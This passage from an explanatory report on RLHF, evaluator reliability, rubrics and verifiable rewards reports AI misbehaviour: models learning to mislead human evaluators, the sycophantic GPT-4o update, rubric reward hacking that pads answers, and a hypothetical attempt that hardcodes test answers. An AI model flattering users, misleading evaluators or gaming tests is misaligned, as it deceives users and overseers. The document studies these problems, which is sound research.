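where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. The reasoning starts from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those that somebody compared, and the best of M random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as M grows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, and so raises the limit by only about 41%. Allowing more divergence than log M supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

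To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models with up to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results, including when they added random noise to the labels. This fits the example of the lawyers' slips, in which noise increases the number of labels needed but doesn't change the order. But their theory assumes that noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula, which always makes a better answer more likely to win than to lose, and this assumption fails when most evaluators miss an error.

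### Evaluators' error rates before and after RLHF

Training that favours whatever evaluators approve might also make a model's errors harder for them to notice. In the example above, s would then fall as training went on. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had reason to expect it, since earlier studies they cite had found that people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

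The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had established the correct answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, and an average of 34 automatic tests per problem determined whether it worked.

The reading model went through RLHF in two separate experiments. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, the team had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly run a couple of simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with evaluators'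 verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

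| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate, so the higher approval was mostly undeserved. In the first reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes than before, so the decline was not due to a few gullible people. Nor did evaluators try less hard, since the programmers spent slightly longer on each program than before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the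 remaining errors misled people far less often.

The finding is weaker than these numbers suggest. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the study's code and found that the reading experiments had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the training examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. Neither the model nor its judge could identify the right answer, so training could only reward arguments that sounded right. The original study's first author replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full passage either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other aids.

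They repeated the general-preferences experiment with full passages and a newer model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or the other two experiments, and they still think it plausible that RLHF can produce misleading models.

A reward model without access to the passage is in effect an evaluator with a detection rate near zero. The reading experiments are therefore fair evidence of what happens when the reward misses nearly all errors, but poor evidence that the reward in ordinary RLHF misses that many. The flaw affected the programming experiment less, because only about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short. But that experiment involved ten evaluators, the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant, and the reward came from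 a pair of tests that stood in for human judgment. Finding out how fast s falls in practice would take a version of the study with sound training and human evaluators, and nobody has published one yet.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one case, training on flawed approval affected a product used by millions of people. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

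OpenAI had meant to improve GPT‑4o's personality. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public explanation, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called this account "relatively thin" but welcomed the fuller one that followed on 2 May.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adding the thumbs ratings as a reward had weakened the influence of other reward models. OpenAI's automatic evaluations did not detect the change. OpenAI had asked its testers to check tone and style but had not asked them to check for sycophancy. Some still said the model seemed slightly "off". Users liked the update in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and OpenAI released it.

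A sincere thumbs-up can still be the wrong thing to train on. A user who gets encouragement for a rash decision likes the answer now and learns later whether it was good advice. The errors in millions of such ratings don't cancel out, because most of them favour praise. The A/B tests couldn't expose this because they, like the training signal, largely measured whether users were pleased. The testers' unease was the only evidence from another source, and a much larger number of favourable reactions outweighed it.

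This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check it against the training data. The company's remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually find out that an answer was bad, but it would do little about mistakes they never discover, such as a defective liability clause that never comes before a court.

### Whether evaluators have a preference to report

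The evaluators discussed so far all had a view, even if a mistaken one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many recorded judgments don't reflect any stable view. Survey researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially unrelated answers. Respondents who have no opinion tend to give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others care about the question but make up their minds on the spot, so their answer depends on the wording or on what they have just been thinking about.

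Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people had rated material on a 100-point scale. They compared the ratings that the same person gave to two very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. This was true of 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

In PRISM, one person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points. The researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical items and attributed 57% to the absence of any real preference, typically about trivial exchanges like this one. They attributed another 32% to views formed on the spot. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, one person gave 100 points to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded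 version of the same request.

Inconsistent evaluators can skew labels in one direction, which collecting more labels won't fix. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the evaluators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen these people out in advance.

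The 13-point difference may partly be an artefact of the scale. Somebody who gives nearly every dangerous request between 90 and 100 points has little room to be inconsistent, and will look both stricter and steadier than others. The PluriHarms comparisons also involve only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering evaluators in this way produces a better reward model. Their analysis does show that a dataset can contain a lot of inconsistency that goes unnoticed if nobody rates anything twice.

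A developer could easily repeat items, for example by showing a lawyer the same pair of clauses a month apart. This would catch carelessness and guesswork but not ignorance, because a lawyer who doesn't know the negligence rule will pick the tidier draft both times. Ghafouri and colleagues note a similar limit. An evaluator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative" can apply her own definition with perfect consistency.

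### Weighting evaluators by reliability

Developers can use existing statistical tools to estimate how reliable each evaluator is and weight her judgments accordingly. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving each evaluator a trust value, which multiplies the gap between the two outputs' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. When the gap is 1.0, an evaluator with a trust value of 1 prefers the better output 73% of the time. At 0, she chooses at random and her judgments don't affect the reward model. At −1, she prefers the better output 27% of the time, and the reward model learns from the opposite of her choices.

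The method learns the trust values and the reward model together, and evaluators don't have to judge the same pairs. On four simulated robot-control tasks in which some experts gave random or reversed judgments, it produced better results than trusting every expert equally. Other researchers have developed related methods for language models. Some of these methods estimate each evaluator's reliability, and others assume that a certain share of labels is wrong at random.

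Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate this reply and accept that richer statistical models could capture much of the inconsistency. They object that different faults need different treatment. A developer should discard a verdict that reflects no preference, but rewrite the question if people's answers depend on its wording. The developer can't tell which to do from a single reliability score.

Shared ignorance is harder for these methods to handle. Reversing every score and every trust value together fits the evaluators' verdicts exactly as well, so the verdicts alone can't show which evaluators are right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that reliable evaluators outnumber those who are systematically wrong.

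The group of one lawyer and four laypeople violates that assumption on the pairs where the lawyer's knowledge matters. When a plain, correct clause is paired with a fluent, defective one, she picks the correct clause 93% of the time, and each layperson picks it 37% of the time. If the method were applied only to such pairs, it would favor the laypeople's choices and start reversing hers. Mixing in easy pairs, on which all five agree, would prevent that, but it would also give the laypeople high trust values, which would then apply to the difficult pairs as well.

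Some methods let an evaluator's reliability vary with the subject, and one that Hosseini and colleagues describe checks its results against a small set of trusted verdicts. This set can break the tie in the lawyer's favour without anyone having to outvote the laypeople. But for a liability clause, the trusted verdicts have to come from someone who knows the negligence rule.

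## How much expertise judging takes, and how it is written down

People often judge work they could not do. Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, and a person can know the negligence rule without being able to draft a liability clause.

### When checking is easier than producing

There is good evidence that checking takes less time than producing. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations turn their own past work into test tasks that took an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupations then compared AI models' results with a human expert's, without being told which was which. A comparison took a little over an hour, perhaps a seventh of the time needed to do the work.

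The evidence that judging work takes less skill than doing it is weaker. GDPval's graders could all have done the tasks themselves, so the test can't show how well someone who couldn't do them would have judged the results. Such a person will judge well if the quality is visible in the work itself, as it is with a backflip. It isn't visible in at least three situations.

- **Hidden errors.** An omission, such as the missing negligence exception, leaves nothing on the page to notice.
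- **Delayed outcomes.** A treatment plan may look sensible and still harm the patient a week later. The evaluator who approved it has usually moved on by then.
- **Missing context.** Whether a cap on liability is a good idea depends on what the supplier sells and how badly it wants the customer. Patwardhan and colleagues gave their graders the request and its reference files, and they left out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge or on talking to colleagues.

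Expertise helps most when errors are hidden. It helps less when outcomes are delayed, because an expert can only predict them. When context is missing, an expert may judge the output less well than the customer who made the request.

Judging work also tends to need narrower knowledge than doing it. A client whose only legal knowledge was the negligence rule could reject the defective clause, but someone would still have to decide that this was the rule to check and tell him what it was.

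### Experts compared with non-experts

The classic measurement of how much expertise matters is *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were completing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Equally skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing would have given 25%. The questions were designed to be hard to answer with a search engine, so the gap is larger than it would be for ordinary science questions. Still, choosing the right answer from four plausible ones is close to what an evaluator does, and on these questions general ability and web search were a poor substitute for training in the field.

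That leaves open how much a developer loses by training a model on non-experts' labels. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) tested this on German restaurant reviews in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. Crowdworkers, students, an AI model and an expert each labelled the same 1,000 sentences, and the team trained the same models on each set of labels. In the easy version of the task, labellers chose what a sentence was about (food or service, for example) and whether the opinion was favourable. In the hard version, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being reviewed. The table gives the strongest model's scores out of 100.

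| Task | Crowdworkers | Students | AI model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Hard | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |

Expertise raised scores by less than a point on the easy task and by six points on the hard one. With another training method, the gap between crowdworkers' and the expert's labels on the hard task was nearly 13 points. But there was only one expert, a doctoral student who had helped make the original dataset, and the only overall difference on the hard task that Donhauser and colleagues report as statistically significant is between crowdworkers and students. Many of the crowdworkers' mistakes also came from not following the instructions, such as marking half a sentence where two words would do, so part of the expert's advantage was a thorough grasp of the rules.

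Non-experts can judge very well when everybody knows something about the subject. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test labelled German TikTok material for hate speech. A specialist then relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them and on 96.3% of those where the crowd had been unanimous.

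Crowdworkers also vary widely in how reliably they judge. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, used an older dataset in which 4,048 crowdworkers had marked Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or not. Individual workers' agreement with the reference labels ranged from 9% to 100%. Random guessing would get about 50%, so the worst workers had presumably misread the instructions. Ghiasvand and colleagues had the model estimate each worker's reliability during training, which beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points across three such datasets. A typical developer should expect a smaller gain, because they had built their training pools from the best and worst workers.

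Creative writing is more complicated, because trained and general readers may want different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages by people and by AI models. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers thought the AI passages were better written. The trained readers also agreed with one another far more. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

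*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds a similar divide across several earlier datasets. Lay readers mostly valued accessible, linguistically rich text, while experts gave more weight to how a theme developed. Neither group is wrong in the way a lawyer who overlooks the negligence rule is wrong. A developer who wants to sell novels to the public has some reason to listen to lay readers.

The trained readers' preference also did not hold once models were trained differently. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and lay verdicts on writing quality was 38.7 points for models that worked from instructions, but 6.7 points for models further trained on a particular author's books. In the second case, both groups preferred the AI passages. One possible explanation in the paper is that the further training removed the clichés and overwrought phrases that experts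 had used to recognise machine prose. If so, part of their skill was spotting phrasing typical of a particular generation of models, which no longer helped once that phrasing was gone.

### How often experts agree, and how often they are wrong

Experts often disagree about whose work is better. In GDPval, a grader's verdict counted as 1 if she preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so if one chose a winner and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement. Agreement averaged 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders had picked a winner at random.

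*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 71.4%, for experts comparing long research reports. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and were unanimous on 57.8% of them. Agreement was highest on law and regulation, with a kappa of 0.50, and lowest on the arts, with 0.35. This mildly supports the idea that legal judgments can serve as evidence, since lawyers' verdicts would be little use if they mostly reflected personal taste.

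The paper treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling for any model trained on these labels, which seems too low. A model that always sided with the majority of the three experts would match an individual expert about 86% of the time, because it would agree with all three on the unanimous pairs and with two of the three on the others.

In medicine, how much experts agree depends heavily on what they are judging. Three health experts graded answers from a maternal health assistant for *MATRI* (2026), and their average kappa was 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for the quality of communication. These numbers are rough, because there were 59 answers and most were not rated by all three experts. Agreement seems to be better when each question is narrow. In HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, graders decide whether an answer meets each criterion.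 Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared leading AI models with medical and science experts on decisions of this kind. The models scored around 80 out of 100 on a measure that balances errors in both directions. Mahmoud and colleagues place this score within the range of agreement between people on HealthBench.

In GDPval, graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. As models improve, experts will probably disagree more about their work, and each verdict will carry less information.

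Experts also make mistakes that they later recognise. When Rein and colleagues excluded clear mistakes of this kind, the experts' accuracy on GPQA rose from 65% to 74%, so about a quarter of their wrong answers had been slips. GDPval's tasks went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, yet the graders still rated 8% of the published tasks as underspecified. In the restaurant study, the expert reviewed 1,435 existing labels that specialists had produced, changed 92 and deleted 10. The guidelines had changed since the specialists' work, so not all of these labels were originally errors.

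Discussion helps people label more consistently. The two people who labelled the restaurant study's test sentences compared notes after each batch, and their agreement on the hard task rose from 63 to 77 out of 100 over five batches. But high agreement alone is little evidence that labels are useful. In the same study, agreement was 90 between repeated runs of the AI model and 50 between students, yet the model's labels and the students' labels were roughly equally useful for training.

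### Rubrics as stored judgment

A rubric lets a developer keep and reuse an expert's judgment. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but doctors correct only part of it at first because correcting too fast is dangerous. The reference answer is about 150 mEq.

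| Criterion, shortened | Points in the printed rubric | Weight used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps, then the reduced dose | 3 | 0.7 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 2 | 0.3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | 0.7 |
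| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | 0.9 for avoiding this |

Suppose a model applies the formula, cites all the patient's values, notes that the condition is severe and calls for caution, and then recommends the full 780 mEq, more than five times the reference dose. Mahmoud and colleagues score an answer by adding the points for merits present and faults avoided, then dividing by the total of all the points, with minus signs ignored. The full-dose answer gets 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 out of 23 points, or 43%.

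Suppose another answer recommends 150 mEq and explains that a partial correction avoids the danger of going too fast, but shows no calculation and doesn't repeat the patient's values. It gets 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 points, also 43%, although a doctor would choose between the two answers without hesitation.

The training weights do better. Gunjal and colleagues sorted the criteria into four categories (essential, important, optional and pitfall) and gave each a fixed weight. The full-dose answer then scores 2.0 out of 5.3, or 38%, and the cautious answer 2.6, or 49%. The difference comes almost entirely from the weight given to mentioning the risk.

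Gunjal and colleagues trained the model by having it write 16 answers to each question and having an AI judge score them against the rubric. The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each score with the group's average and makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If the average score were 43%, the training weights would push the model towards the cautious answer and away from the full dose. The printed points would not push it in either direction.

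Weights mattered less in practice than this example suggests. Removing them in one test changed the result by less than two points. In the best version, the AI judge read the rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, without doing any arithmetic.

Gunjal and colleagues then compared several ways of using expert knowledge to train a small model. They tested each version on 1,000 HealthBench questions kept out of training.

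| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| AI judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| AI judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by an AI model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by an AI model with reference answers | 35.9% |

HealthBench is itself marked by rubric, which gave models trained on rubrics an advantage. The last three rows still show that an AI model could write rubrics as useful as the doctors' if it had a good answer to work from, and that it did somewhat worse without one. The doctors seem to have contributed mostly knowledge of the right answer, which the developer could collect as either answers or rubrics.

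Writing criteria from scratch is harder. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, two people independently wrote yes-or-no checks without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists into a rubric of two to ten checks, keeping what they agreed on. AI judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time. Accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the human rubrics.

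Only the rubric had changed, so these judges could check fairly well once they were told what to check, but were poor at working that out themselves. They handled explicit instructions well but missed requirements that a request only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest, even if the request doesn't mention them. Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges, so the gap would probably be smaller on everyday requests.

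Rubrics are also useful for tasks that have a correct answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bogus steps in a mathematical argument, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### What a rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues ran an approximate test of Al-Dahle's objection that a rubric covers only what its author knew to measure. They trained a small model on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics from a machine-generated collection, using an AI judge that applied the criteria fairly accurately. Three leading AI models then compared the small model's answers from before and after training.

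These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). They were 2.8 times as long.

The rubrics help to explain why, because 90.2% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and 8.6% to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted material. During training, the model met many more criteria of the first kind and slightly fewer of the second. Doctors' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, but still gave 76% of the weight to the first kind.

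So rubric training can do the damage that Al-Dahle predicts, but the rubric writers' ignorance only partly explains it. Everyone who writes a medical rubric knows that answers should be accurate, but it is much easier to list seven things a good answer contains than all the false statements a bad one might make. Gunjal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Leaving the pitfalls out of their machine-written rubrics did not change the result, and they suspect that writing useful pitfalls requires someone who can foresee how a model will fail.

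The size of the effect is uncertain because all the judges were AI models and Mahmoud and colleagues trained one model per setting. In science, the harm was smaller. The supposedly rubric-free judges were also told to mark down padding and count false claims, which amounts to a short general rubric. The result could equally mean that five broad headings caught what some 26 specific criteria per question had missed.

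Other gains in rubric scores deserve some suspicion for the same reason. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports improvements of 3 to 7 percentage points, but AI judges did the grading, and one of them often gave scores 1.5 to 2 times as high as another's.

Several teams are working on ways to fix rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric and fixes them before training starts. Dropping criteria can't supply missing ones, but a developer could add them by having experts read the model's output partway through training and write criteria for the faults they find. This would be the rubric equivalent of collecting fresh comparisons, and it needs experts who can recognise faults that aren't yet on any list.

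### The market for expert evaluators

Developers were once less selective about whom they hired. Coyne quotes Anthropic's researchers as saying that in 2022 they chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They banned a few for very poor work and let the rest interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

One reason for the change since then is that, on many tasks, models have become better than the people who used to grade them. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues from earlier studies that reward models already outperform non-expert evaluators in many cases, so only the best human judgments can improve them further. This would explain why developers pay so much more for specialists than for a large volume of judgments.

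Donhauser and colleagues paid their crowdworkers £9 an hour, the rate their recruitment platform recommended. The total came to about 41p per sentence, with three people labelling each one. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered roughly twenty times as much, $250 an hour, to experts in mathematics and 30 academic subjects recruited through Surge AI. The paper still describes getting the experts to agree as a significant challenge. The researchers eventually told them to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. These pay figures come from the researchers themselves, and commercial rates may differ.

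Expert evaluation also takes many hours. In the published part of GDPval, each of 220 tasks had nine comparisons per model, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, testing one model would take about a year of full-time work. OpenAI hasn't published what it paid, but at Mercor's advertised average of $111 an hour, the bill would be around $220,000. Medical rubrics divide the work into smaller decisions, but the total is still large. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), two separate groups of physicians each reviewed 5,750 answers from AI models, with up to 30 yes-or-no decisions per answer.

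Experts are expensive to hire, which makes reusable rubrics attractive. Doctors wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and Gunjal and colleagues could train a model on some of them without hiring a doctor themselves.

OpenAI's requirements for GDPval's experts included at least four years in the occupation, a record of promotion or professional recognition, a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The experts it chose had 14 years' experience on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants got to contribute tasks.

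## Training on tests, proofs and games instead of human judgments

Developers can avoid paying experts to evaluate a model's answers when a program, such as a unit test, can score them. These scores, called verifiable rewards, also make a reward model unnecessary.

### One round of training

Suppose the task is to write a function that counts the working days in a notice period, leaving out weekends and public holidays. An engineer has written tests that call the function with dates for which she knows the right answer. Training then takes four steps.

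1. The model writes several attempts at the task, say eight. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program runs the tests on every attempt. An attempt that passes them all earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.
3. The training software compares each reward with the rest of the group. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread, is 0.433. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure.
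4. Training makes the words of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to these scores.

This is the group relative policy optimisation that Gunjal and colleagues used with rubrics, except that the reward comes from a test. The scores depend on how many attempts pass.

| Passes out of 8 | Score for a pass | Score for a failure |
|---|---|---|
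| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

A success counts most when it is rare, but the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups, compared with 10% of groups for a model that solves it 25% of the time. The tasks therefore have to be near the limit of what the model can do, and the developer needs harder ones as the model improves.

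The checker tests only the result, so if two mistakes in a passing attempt cancel out, training reinforces both. Gaps in the tests cause a worse problem. Suppose a third attempt does no counting and just returns the right numbers for the dates in the tests. Three attempts now pass, and each gets +1.29, so training reinforces the cheat as much as the two real solutions.

### Games, then mathematics

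Games were the first major success of learning without human judgments. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of each game and no human games to study. For each position, a neural network gave each possible move a probability and estimated who would win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network's first choice. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to choose the moves the search had chosen and to predict each game's result. The improved network then made the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best existing programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

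Self-play also keeps the tasks at the right difficulty. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so neither side wins every game and the player always has something to learn. A language model solving mathematics problems has no such opponent, so somebody has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model could improve by training on a fixed set of problems (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The team took a pre-trained model, had it write 16 answers to each question, and rewarded it for correct final answers in mathematics, for code that passed tests and for following a set format. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.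 The team avoided reward models for these tasks because it expected the language model to exploit their flaws.

The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the released version, DeepSeek brought back human judgments for the qualities that no program could check. It added examples of readable reasoning and a last stage of training that included reward models based on preferences.

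By 2026 the leading models had moved from contest problems to open questions. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had produced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Each settled a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and that none had gaps. People still did part of the work. According to a company statement quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then translated them into Lean.

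### Human judgment as a ceiling

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a forceful case against relying on evaluators. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They call an evaluator's verdict a prejudgment, because she gives it before anyone has seen what the answer leads to. They argue that a system trained on such verdicts can't get past what its evaluators can appreciate, because an evaluator may mark down a strategy that is better than any she knows, and training will then remove it.

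Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an AI's actions instead. A tutoring system could learn from exam results, and a health assistant from measurements of its user's sleep. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a proof checker. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI existing human knowledge leaves open "how it can learn for itself to solve problems".

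There is evidence for the ceiling outside mathematics. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which a model trained on chemists' unpublished failures chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the model learned from consequences, while the chemists' choices were prejudgments. The paper also cites work showing that preference training narrows a model's outputs towards what evaluators already agree on, which makes new hypotheses harder to find.

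Even research can be scored. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues scored automated researchers (AI agents that carry out research) on a set of specified alignment failures, which are cases where a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Scoring makes progress on alignment look more like progress on a game. But the score covers only the failures in the set, so a failure that nobody thought to include doesn't affect the agents' score.

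Training on human judgments can also take a system further than the argument suggests, because evaluators can reward a backflip they couldn't perform. The limit is the point where evaluators can no longer tell better from worse, which in some fields may be far above the best human work.

The proposed remedy depends on how quickly and completely consequences show up. Bisht and colleagues compare three kinds of check. A proof checker takes seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation of whether a new material is stable takes hours and gives only an approximate answer. Making the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result. A liability clause is even harder to check, since its real test is a court case that may come years later or never.

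Someone also has to choose which consequence to measure. An assistant rewarded for its user's hours of sleep could learn to recommend sedatives. Silver and Sutton anticipate this problem and suggest that users' feedback should set the overall goal, while measured signals guide the details. People would stop grading individual answers but would still decide what counts as success. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) expects agents to go further and design their own reward signals.

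### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model tried about 4,000 problems, and most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems the model tried.

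The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes a mathematician as saying that a person who had done this would instantly win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. OpenAI did not release the model's name or prompts, as Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* notes, so outsiders can't tell how much of this ability came from verifiable rewards. The result is still the strongest sign yet that AI systems can go beyond what any evaluator could have shown them.

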